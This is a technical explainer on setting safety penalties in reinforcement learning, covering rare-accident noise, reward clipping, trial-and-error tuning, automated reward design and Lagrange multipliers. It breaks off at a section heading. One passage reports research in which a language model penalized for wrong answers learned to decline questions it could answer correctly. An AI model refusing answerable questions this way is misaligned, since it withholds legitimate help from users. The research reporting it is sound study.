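Even with an explicit limit on risk, the program needs a reward for moving into an unsafe state. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) shows that this reward can still decide the outcome. In the paper, a robot crosses a grid, loses 1 point per move and must survive at least 10% of the time. All three possible paths meet this requirement. The published scores imply that the riskiest path fails 87.5% of the time, the middle path 10% and the detour never.

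| Reward for entering an unsafe state | Reckless path | Middle path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3.8 | −8 |
| −10 | −11.75 | −4.8 | −8 |
| −100 | −90.5 | −13.8 | −8 |

With a reward of 0, the reckless path scores best because most trips end early and the robot stops losing points. With −100, the robot takes the detour. Of these rewards, only −10 leads to the middle path, which Van Havermaet and colleagues consider the right one. Under the exchange-rate rule, the middle path scores best when P is between about 1.03 (0.8/0.775), where it overtakes the reckless path, and 42 (4.2/0.1), where the detour overtakes it.

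A stricter limit would stop the robot from always taking the reckless path, but not from taking the detour, because a limit on risk doesn't discourage too much caution. Van Havermaet and colleagues point out that the designer had to know the rewards and risks of each path in advance to choose −10.

Their solution is to keep the unsafe reward out of the part of the algorithm that maximises task reward, and rely on the limit for safety. The robot normally learns from the difference between what happened and what it expected. When it enters an unsafe state, the program sets this difference to zero. For that step, this has the same effect as giving the robot the value it expected from the rest of the trip, so failure brings neither a gain nor a loss. In two simulated navigation tasks, the method removed the need to tune the unsafe reward. It still assigns a value to an unfinished trip, but the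 designer no longer has to choose the number.

### When the agent adds its own risk

Some of the risk may come from randomness in the agent's policy rather than from the world. In soft actor-critic, for example, a temperature setting controls how random the policy is. Massiani and colleagues prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that a large enough finite penalty can make the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer likes.

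The required penalty grows slowly with the level of safety. If an agent has one safe and one fatal action, and the fatal one should have probability δ, their values must differ by

temperature × ln((1 − δ)/δ)

At a temperature of 1, a risk of one in a thousand requires a difference of 6.9, and a risk of one in a million requires 13.8. The required difference is proportional to the temperature, so any fixed penalty becomes too small if the designer raises the temperature far enough. But on the wet square, no penalty can bring the risk below one in ten, because the policy doesn't affect how slippery the floor is.

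Rewarding randomness can also make the agent more robust to disturbances. Near a cliff the agent has fewer safe moves, so it can collect less of the reward for randomness and tends to keep away. Massiani and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that started upright and failed if it tipped past 90 degrees, with a penalty of 90. The task reward favoured leaning at 40 degrees, further than the motor could hold. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright. They also withstood stronger disturbances when the researchers had each agent always take its most likely action, added random disturbances to those actions and ran 100 episodes at each temperature. A one-legged robot, with a penalty of 500, showed the same pattern but hopped more slowly.

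The training had no such disturbances, and the proofs assume that each action has only one possible result, so the evidence for robustness comes only from the experiments. The temperature is a second setting that affects the trade-off between safety and reward. In the cliff example, raising it moves the agent's path further from the edge but makes the trip longer. If it is too high, the agent may never reach the goal.

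## Why can a very large finite penalty spoil learning?

For the delivery robot, any penalty between 192 and 79,992 makes the long route the best choice, so a designer might pick 10,000 to stay well above the lower threshold. In theory, the best policy is the same anywhere in that range, and Kolobov and colleagues found that planning programs that know every transition probability can handle far larger penalties. But a learning agent has to estimate the risks from its own accidents, usually with a neural network, and a large penalty can make the same policy much harder to find.

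### Rare accidents and noisy averages

Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 trips and P is 10,000. The penalty costs 10 points per trip on average, but no trip costs 10 points. Of every 1,000 trips, about 999 cost nothing and one costs 10,000. If we ignore any variation in the task reward, the standard deviation of the return is

P × √(p(1 − p)) = 10,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 316

where p is the failure probability. Averaging over n trips divides this figure by √n, which gives the standard error of the average. If the agent has to notice a difference of 2 points in task reward, the standard error must fall at least to 2:

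316/√n = 2, so n = (316/2)² ≈ 25,000

Even after 25,000 trips, the noise is as large as the difference. For the difference between two such policies to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 200,000 trips with each. With a penalty of 100, it needs about 20 with each, because the number of trips needed grows with the square of the penalty.

A larger penalty doesn't help the agent measure the risk any sooner. The average penalty and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the penalty's size, P, so their ratio stays the same. Estimating the average with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 trips for any P.

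Most algorithms update the policy after far fewer trips. In a batch of 100, there is a 90% chance of no accident, and the policy then looks perfectly safe. If the batch contains one accident, the estimated average loss is 100 points per trip, ten times the true figure. The agent therefore ignores the risk most of the time and occasionally overreacts to it.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) applies this reasoning to road accidents. In its example, a drive without an accident earns between −1 and 1. To keep the accident probability below p, the penalty must be much larger than 1/p, or its average effect will be too small to outweigh the task reward. If the target is one accident in a billion drives, the penalty might be 10 billion. The standard deviation of the reward per drive is then about 316,000, while the rewards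 for accident-free drives differ by at most 2. At that accident rate, the agent also sees only one accident per billion drives on average.

Policy-gradient methods usually reduce noise by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the normal return, from each return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough here, because the agent must estimate the baseline from the same noisy returns. They instead take accident prevention out of the learning problem. A learned policy makes decisions such as the target speed and which cars to give way to, and a conventional planner finds a path that obeys fixed safety rules. They demonstrated this design on a difficult merging manoeuvre but didn't compare it with a penalty.

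### One huge target in a shared network

One accident with a very large finite penalty can disturb the estimates for many other states, even though a finite penalty can't by itself fill a network with infinities as −∞ does. For example, the simple network from earlier, V = wx + b, might have w = 3 and b = 0 when the robot has an accident at x = 2, where the estimate is 6 and the target is −10,000. If training changes b by 0.01 times the error and w by 0.01 times the error times x, then w falls to about −197 and b to about −100. The estimate at x = 5 drops from 15 to about −1,086, even if the robot has never had an accident there.

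Ordinary trips gradually repair this damage, but the training objective still gives accidents far more weight. An error of 2 adds 4 to the total squared error, while an error of 10,000 adds 100 million. A network that can't fit everything will therefore fit the penalty first. An error of only 0.1% of the penalty is 10 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two routes that differ by 2.

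An early remedy was reward clipping. DeepMind's DQN (deep Q-network), which combined Q-learning with a neural network, learned to play dozens of Atari games in the 2010s. It clipped every reward to the range −1 to 1, so the same training settings could work for games with very different scores.

Clipping to this range removes information about the size of a safety penalty. In the version of the grid where the robot slips on the wet square one time in a hundred, the two routes tie at P = 162, so a designer who sets P to 10,000 wants the robot to go round. After clipping, the goal is worth 1 and the pit −1, and this would also be true if P were a billion. The ratio is the same as for a goal of 10 and a penalty of 10, so the best policy is to cross the wet square.

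Dividing all rewards by the same number preserves their ratios and therefore the best policy. PopArt, a later DeepMind method, rescales automatically by tracking the mean and spread of the targets and training the network on normalised targets. When the mean or spread changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the unnormalised estimates stay the same. This prevents a change of scale from disrupting the network, but it doesn't make small differences easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 316, a task difference of 2 becomes 0.006.

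Another option is gradient clipping, which limits the size of each change to the weights. The penalty keeps its full size in the target, but each accident has less influence on the estimates than it should.

Rescaling can also weaken the safety signal if the program does it separately for each situation. *Plan-R1* (2025) analyses a driving planner that generates several plans for the same traffic situation and divides their rewards by the spread within that group. An unsafe step reduces a plan's reward to zero, which widens the spread. Under the paper's assumptions, groups that contain unsafe plans therefore get less weight in training than groups with only safe plans. In language-model training, a similar normalisation can make every penalty act like a penalty of 1, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

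### Learning to stay at home

An untrained robot has far more accidents than a trained one. With a penalty of 10,000, the delivery robot's long route earns about 7 points per trip once the robot can drive it properly, which is better than staying at home. But if the robot crashes on half its early trips, it loses about 5,000 points per trip on average. It loses nothing by staying at home, so it may stop going out before it learns to drive.

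The size of the penalty determines how reliable the robot must be before a trip looks worthwhile. If a successful trip earns 8 points and a crash loses P points, the robot breaks even at a failure probability of 8/(8 + P). With P = 200, this is one crash in 26 trips. With P = 10,000, it is one in 1,251, and the robot has to become that reliable while estimating that practice trips aren't worth making.

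In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues briefly warn that large penalties can destabilise training and leave an agent "refusing to move". Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning in a grid with lava.

Sometimes the caution is temporary. *BXRL* (2026) describes a simulated driving agent whose reward depended mainly on avoiding collisions. In the first million steps of a deliberately slowed training run, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By 4 million steps, the rate was 0.85. The agent learned to speed up only after that, accepting a few more collisions for extra reward. It could probably recover because even a slow car sometimes speeds up, which lets the agent experience the reward for going faster, whereas an agent that stayed parked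 would not get that experience.

However, an agent that does nothing useful isn't necessarily avoiding a penalty. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) often rotated on the spot until its time ran out, even though running out of time carried the same penalty as a collision. The researchers added a further penalty for staying in a small area for more than three steps.

A language model penalized for wrong answers can learn to decline questions it could answer correctly. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions. It gained a point for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one and scored 0 for declining. The training set contained enough hard questions that answering all of them lost points on average. The researchers tested the model on 500 separate questions of a kind it was good at. Within ten training steps, its median probability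 of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

The hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones too. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The same weights influence whether the model answers either kind, so penalties on hard questions also suppressed answers to easy ones. A model that almost never answers also has almost no chance to discover that answering would earn more reward. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. This problem is hard to spot in the training curve, because declining every question raises the average reward from a negative number to zero.

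### Forgetting the accident

An agent can also learn to avoid a danger and later return to it. DQN and many later algorithms train on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience that discards the oldest entries when it is full. Once an agent has learned to avoid accidents, it stops adding them to the buffer, and the old ones are eventually discarded. The penalty then has no effect on training, however large it is. Training on other experience still changes the shared weights, so the value estimates near the danger can drift upwards until the agent tries it again.

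*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with a simple game. A player stands on a hill that rises from position 0 on the left to position 1 on the right. Each turn, the player receives a reward equal to the current position and moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. Going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to move right below a certain position and left above it. A DQN agent soon learned to avoid the fall, but with more training it began to move right in every state. In Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN agents settled at a constant, nonzero failure rate.

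Lipton and colleagues say that large negative rewards don't solve the problem. Their claim follows from how the buffer works, but they report no experiment with different penalty sizes.

Keeping all past experience doesn't help much either. If 100 accidents are spread among 10 million stored moves and each update uses 32 moves, an accident appears about once in 3,125 updates. The agent could replay accidents more often. *Replay For Safety* (2021) proposes favouring actions with highly variable rewards, and the worst outcomes of those actions. Replaying an accident ten times as often as it happens affects the estimated value roughly as much as making its penalty ten times larger, so the agent becomes more cautious. The paper's convergence argument assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which we don't want near a cliff. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying catastrophes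 more often and found no improvement over ordinary DQN.

Their solution is a second network, the "fear model", which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of moves. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, stored separately, so old accidents remain in its training data. The program multiplies the estimated probability by a safety weight and subtracts the result from the DQN's target.

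In the hill game, with a weight of 40 and a warning distance of 5 moves, every agent with a fear model eventually stopped falling. In Cart-Pole, a warning of 5 moves was often too late to keep the pole up, so the researchers used 20. On three Atari games, the agents with fear models all earned more reward than ordinary DQN, though in Seaquest they lost lives about as often. Training was more stable when the researchers raised the weight gradually from zero, which suggests that even a penalty the agent can't forget may destabilize training if it is applied at full strength too early.

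### When a penalty of 1,000 worked

In some recent robotics experiments, a large penalty did produce safe behaviour. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared penalties of 1 and 1,000 for every step in an unsafe state. They trained ten agents with each penalty using soft actor-critic and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. In one task, a simulated vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but going beyond 1.8 metres was unsafe. In the other, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a loop whose top was above a 3-metre ceiling.

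| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle | Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Vehicle | Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor | Penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor | Penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor | Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.59 m |

The smaller penalty was probably too small even in theory. Under the paper's reward formula, a vehicle that stopped at the 1.8-metre limit when the path reached 2.5 metres lost about 7.6 points per step for its position error, while the penalty for crossing the limit was only 1 point.

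The larger penalty made the agents safe, but it didn't lead them to the best safe policy. Yun and colleagues' method corrects each action so that a learned backup policy can still bring the machine to safety. In the vehicle task, it never broke the limit, and it followed the path more closely in position, speed and heading than the agents with the large penalty. Neither kind of agent incurred a penalty in the tests, so the better-tracking policy would have scored higher even under the reward with P = 1,000 that the large-penalty agents were trained on.

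Several features of the experiment made a large penalty easier to learn from. The path led into the unsafe region, so violations weren't rare. A vehicle that stood still lost 20 points per step for its speed error alone, so doing nothing was a poor way to avoid the penalty. The program also limited the size of each weight change. For the quadrotor, Yun and colleagues started the penalty agents from a policy that could already fly the loop, to avoid poor early exploration. The experiment compares only two penalties, so it doesn't show how far above 1,000 a designer could set the penalty.

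### The best weight differs between tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower range of weights on agents that already had a safety filter. The filter replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and the penalty was a weight times the squared size of this correction. Agents were therefore penalized for relying on the filter, not for accidents. The table gives the average task reward for TD3, an algorithm that learns a policy with no randomness in its choice of actions, when the filter was treated as part of the environment. Higher is better, so −10 is better than −50.

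| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Navigating round obstacles | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

A weight of 2 worked best for the quadrotor and worst for the pendulum. Results varied a lot between runs, so the quadrotor's improvement may be partly chance, but the pendulum's decline is too large to dismiss easily as chance.

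The pendulum result is also hard to explain as a trade of reward for safety. Agents trained without a penalty almost never needed the filter in the tests, so their policy would have incurred almost no penalty at any of these weights. It would still have been far better than the policies learned with a weight of 2, so the larger weight had made a good policy harder to find.

The algorithm also matters. Markgraf and colleagues repeated the tests with A2C, which learns a stochastic policy. On the pendulum, A2C scored −177 without a penalty and −25 with a penalty weight of 0.5, but −156 with a weight of 2. On the navigation task, raising the weight from zero to 2 increased the average number of corrections from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to discourage them.

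## How do engineers choose the penalty by hand?

Most engineers choose a penalty by trial and error. They guess a value, train an agent and watch what it does. If the agent has too many accidents, they raise the penalty, and if it does too little, they lower it. Then they train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

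Testing each new penalty value takes a full training run, because the designer can't see a penalty's effect until an agent has learned to respond to it. A run takes moments on the nine-square grid. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a racing agent for the video game takes about ten days on one specialised processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. On that equipment, trying seven values of one penalty in turn would take ten weeks. Testing every combination of two penalties with seven values each would take 49 runs, or about 16 months, and adding a third penalty would bring that to 343 runs, or more than nine years.

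The right value also moves when something else changes. On the grid, a more valuable goal calls for a larger penalty, as we saw, and the discount factor matters too. At M1 the short and long routes tie when

P = 90γ − 100γ³

With γ = 0.9 this gives 8.1, and with γ = 0.8 it gives 20.8. With γ = 0.95 the result is slightly negative, so the robot goes round the wet square even with no penalty. Engineers often adjust the discount factor to make learning easier. If they lower it from 0.9 to 0.8 and leave the penalty at 10, the robot starts crossing the wet square.

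### Two good settings out of 49

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues measured how rare good penalty settings become when an agent has to meet several requirements. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. Each of these three requirements had its own penalty. The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with every combination.

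With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied, and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the lava requirement added, two of the 49 agents met both requirements and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents both complied and did the task well.

The number of requirements is only part of the reason for this. Avoiding lava interferes with walking to a goal much more than looking at a marker does, so the lava penalty had to be large enough to make the agent avoid lava but small enough that it still walked to the goal. Some combinations may also have failed through bad luck in training, which an engineer who trains only one agent per setting can't distinguish from a bad penalty.

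### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 participants, mostly graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, who had an hour to train an agent for a small grid game. The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

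In this simple game, 53% of the participants submitted rewards whose optimal policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. One of them chose these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

With a reward of 1 for the best state and −1 for the worst, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though those values look reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that sets off for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing a point per step.

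Most participants (83%) chose rewards by asking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that an agent's rewards add up over time. Someone who sets a safety penalty can easily make the same mistake. A crash may seem a hundred times as bad as a delivery is good, but a penalty of that size has little effect if the robot makes ten thousand deliveries per crash.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward tuned for one learning algorithm often works badly with another. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had already tried a reward that did much better than their submission with one of three standard algorithms. A variant of DQN scored 138,092 over training with one participant's abandoned reward and 1,031 with the submitted one.

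To see how common this is, the researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Changing the learning rate had a similar effect. The scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how fast an agent learns, and the game has no catastrophic outcome. Still, an engineer who changes the algorithm or its settings should probably test the penalty again.

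### Working back to a crash rate

Engineers usually stop tuning when the agent behaves acceptably, and the resulting penalty can imply a level of risk that nobody would choose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated this level for published research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

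The method applies the exchange-rate rule in reverse, starting from the penalty and finding the risk. It compares three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p the chance of success, driving and parking tie when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the rewards came from a 2018 study of crossing intersections. The car received 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 metres, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit. The totals are then

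success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

crash: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1

parked: −1

and the tie is at p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. That is about five successful crossings per crash. Counting the half-crossing that ends in the crash, the car covers about 0.11 km per collision. An agent that crashed slightly less often than this would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

This was one of the more cautious rewards. Nine of the rewards contained enough information for the comparison. In seven of them, a trip that ended in a crash scored higher than staying parked, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where road safety standards don't apply. Under the most cautious reward, driving and staying parked scored the same at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

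The human figures cover all kinds of driving, and a kilometre of intersections is surely more dangerous than a kilometre of motorway. The trip lengths are also partly guesses. But even with a tenfold error, every one of these rewards would set a safety standard far below that of the drunk teenagers.

To match the drunk teenagers' crash rate, the intersection study would have needed a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. Each successful crossing is worth 1.8 points more than parking, and a crash is worth P − 0.9 points less, where P is the penalty. The drunk teenagers drive about 2,000 km per crash, which is 100,000 crossings, so P would have to be about 100,000 × 1.8.

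A penalty of that size could easily stop the car from learning to drive, for the reasons in the previous section. Knox and colleagues accept this, but don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. They suggest that designers first write down the penalty that reflects the real harm. Designers can then start training with a smaller penalty and raise it to the full value as the driving improves, much as Lipton and colleagues did with their fear model.

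### Checks that need no training

The crash-rate calculation takes a few minutes and no training, so it makes sense to do it before the first run. It can rule out a penalty that is far too small, but it can't show whether an agent will learn with a larger one.

The designer also needs an acceptable crash rate or a price for a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring all rewards and penalties in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if one point of reward stands for one dollar, the penalty for a fatal crash should be at least 11.6 million points.

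Another check compares the reward with a person's judgments of recorded examples. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. An expert had already watched pairs of landing attempts and picked the better one in each. After every change to the weights, all participants could see the total reward for each attempt. Six also saw a score between −1 and 1 for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices.

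The researchers then trained agents with the final weights. On average, the landers touched down on the target in 63% of attempts for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The standard error for the second group was also 20 percentage points. Since that group had five people, one person's weights must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. The result is encouraging but rests on very few people. Choosing the weights was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments per person with the score and 50 without.

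This kind of score is much less useful for setting the size of a safety penalty. Suppose an expert compares recordings of the delivery robot's trips on its two routes, and some trips end in a wreck. Any positive penalty ranks the wrecks below the safe deliveries, so penalties of 200 and 200,000 get the same score. To tell them apart, the expert would have to compare risks, for example by saying whether two extra points per trip justify a failure rate of one in a hundred. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score as a design tool, also warns that it can mislead if people's stated preferences don't match their real ones.

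### Sweeping by factors of ten

Designers who have little idea of the right size often try penalties that differ by a factor of ten. For the delivery robot, a designer might train once with each of the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. If training finds the best policy each time, the robot takes the short route with the first three values and the long route with the next two, and it stays home with the last. The sweep works because the long route is best over a wide range of penalties, from 192 to 79,992.

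In the experiment with the marker and the lava, the two successful pairs of penalties were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. A designer who tried only 0.1, 1 and 10 for each penalty would have missed both.

Engineers who sweep over several weights also need a rule for choosing one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule for choosing among eight safety weights from 0.3 to 1,000, each about three times the previous one. The researchers first excluded weights beyond the point where the average return fell to 75% of its level without a penalty. From the remaining weights whose return was not clearly lower than with no penalty, they chose the one with the fewest safety violations. In one of the tasks no weight qualified, so they used 0.3, which came closest.

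A fixed rule like this makes the choice repeatable, but it puts task reward first and uses safety to choose between weights with about the same task reward. That is almost the reverse of a safety-first ordering. For the delivery robot, it would rule out the long route, because that route's return of 8 is clearly below 9.9.

To save time, designers often vary one weight and hold the others fixed. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) did this for simulated people pointing at targets, using effort weights from 0.05 to 20. Lowering the effort weight didn't always make movements faster, and a large bonus for success helped in one task but hurt in another. So these results may not carry over to a new task, and varying one weight at a time gives little information about the effect of changing two together.

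### Starting strong and easing off

The order in which engineers try penalties matters if a bad agent could do damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, suggest starting with a strong penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. A badly chosen penalty then tends to make the agent idle instead of dangerous.

The penalty is for side effects, not accidents. It measures how much an action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to earn a set of other, randomly generated rewards. The program divides this change by the total the agent could have earned from those rewards, then multiplies by a safety weight λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses that whole total and the fraction is 1. The net reward for reaching a goal worth 1 is therefore 1 − λ.

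If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the job. In one test, an agent could reach its goal by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck, or by taking a slightly longer route around it. The agent took the longer route when λ was 0.67, but pushed the crate into the corner when λ was small. A designer who starts with λ above 1 and gradually lowers it would therefore find the careful behaviour first.

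Turner and colleagues tested this only in small grid worlds, but the delivery robot example shows why it matters whether the designer lowers or raises the penalty. If the designer starts at P = 1,000,000 and divides by ten each time, the robot stays home at 1,000,000 and 100,000, then takes the long route at 10,000. If the designer starts at 1 and works up, the robot immediately makes deliveries by the dangerous route. It has a 37% chance of completing its first 100 trips without an accident, so the designer may well stop raising the penalty there.

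Lowering the penalty until the robot is useful can make it unsafe. If roadworks close the long route, the robot stays home at P = 1,000, but at P = 100 it takes the short route and fails once in a hundred trips. To avoid this, the designer has to decide beforehand how much risk is too much, and give up on the task if no penalty makes the robot both useful and safe enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds such a limit into a method based on Turner and colleagues' penalty, adjusting the penalty's weight during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

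The designer can also mistake a learning problem for a penalty that is too large. If the robot stays home at P = 10,000 only because it stopped practising too early, the designer may lower the penalty further than necessary, and the robot may then take the short route. One precaution is to start each training run with a robot that can already drive, as Yun and colleagues did with their quadrotor.

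### Handing the search to a language model

Because this work is repetitive, several research groups have used language models to do it. The model reads a description of the task and writes a reward function, including its weights, as a short program. A computer trains agents with several versions, and the model revises the best one based on the results.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these systems. In one example, a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. The trained agents' success rates ranged from 0% with the worst reward to 89% with the best. Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. According to the paper, this is probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, which is what engineers do by hand.

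*ERFSL* (2026) automates the adjustment of weights more directly. It starts with five sets of weights that put all parts of the reward on a similar scale, then a language model proposes raising or lowering them based on the training logs. Engineers who tune by hand often aim for a similar balance. *MENTOR* (2025), which trains language models to use tools, adjusted the weights by hand whenever one part of the reward outweighed the others. Balance is a doubtful goal for a safety penalty because designers often want the penalty to outweigh everything else when an accident happens.

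Automated search can also deal with the problem that Booth and colleagues found. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) searches for the reward and the learning algorithm's settings together, because the best choice of each depends on the other.

The search still needs a way to rank agents. If it ranks delivery robots by average task reward, it will choose a penalty below 192. If it ranks them by accidents alone, it will choose one above 79,992, and the robot will stay home. It will choose a penalty that produces the long route only if the score already includes a weight on accidents or a limit on them. Someone has to set that weight or limit, so the designer faces the same decision as before.

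Ma and colleagues used a model that can interpret video, rather than a numerical score, to judge agents trained to race in Gran Turismo. The model compared the agents in pairs and picked a winner, and a person then commented on the winner's driving. The intermediate training runs were a fifth of the usual length. The system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward experts had refined over a long time. Good racing is fairly easy to judge from video, unlike many safety problems.

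*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see in a video, so a model that judges the robot from video could miss it. Two of the researchers also reviewed recordings from the other tasks. In some, the camera angle hid whether the robot had succeeded, but a model had scored them anyway. The researchers had these recordings made again.

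## Can an algorithm set the penalty?

A designer who tunes a penalty by hand needs a full training run to test each value. An algorithm can instead change the penalty while the agent trains, according to how often the agent fails. The most common method uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a safety weight that the program adjusts until the agent stays within a constraint budget. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), such methods dominate safe reinforcement learning for agents that don't learn a model of their environment.

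The designer chooses a budget, such as one failure per 1,000 trips. The program runs the current policy for a while and measures its average safety cost. It raises the weight if the cost is over the budget and lowers it if the cost is under. It then trains the policy a little further on the task reward minus the weighted cost, and starts again. The rule for the weight is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

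where λ is the weight, d is the budget and η is a step size. The max stops the weight from becoming negative, which would reward accidents. Bista describes the multiplier as a learned price for breaking the constraint.

The rule comes from the score R − P × (f − 0.001) that we used for the delivery robot. It moves P up or down towards 192, the value at which the robot's best score was lowest.

### Three updates for the delivery robot

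Suppose the starting weight is 100, the step size is 10,000 and the budget is 0.001. For simplicity, assume the robot switches immediately to the best route for each weight and the program has the exact failure rates.

| Update | Weight before | Route | Failure rate | Change in weight | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Short | 0.01 | 10,000 × 0.009 = +90 | 190 |
| 2 | 190 | Short | 0.01 | 10,000 × 0.009 = +90 | 280 |
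| 3 | 280 | Long | 0.0001 | 10,000 × (−0.0009) = −9 | 271 |

The weight then falls by 9 per update until it is back at 190. The robot takes the short route once, the weight jumps to 280, and the cycle repeats. In every 11 updates, the robot spends one on the short route and ten on the long one, so its average failure rate is exactly 0.001. This is the same mixture as the best random policy, which takes the short route with probability 1/11. But no single policy in the cycle is that random policy, and a designer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a robot that always takes the short route.

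Real measurements are also noisy. If each update uses a batch of 100 trips, 37% of the batches on the short route contain no accident. After such a batch, the weight falls by 10 when it should rise by 90.

If no policy can meet the budget, the weight keeps rising. Suppose the robot can't stay home and the designer allows only one failure in 100,000 trips. The robot exceeds this budget even on the long route, so the weight rises by 0.9 with every update and slowly climbs toward the infinite penalty it was meant to replace. A budget of zero has a similar effect wherever failures remain possible, because the failure rate can't fall below zero, so the weight can never come down.

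Programmers therefore often cap the weight. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* used the sweep over fixed weights described earlier to set caps of 1 to 30 across five simulated environments. The average multiplier peaked between 25% and 46% of the cap. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe learning algorithms, users often have to set the starting weight and the step size by hand. The agent may earn little reward if either is too large and may break the constraint if they are too small.

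### The case for a budget

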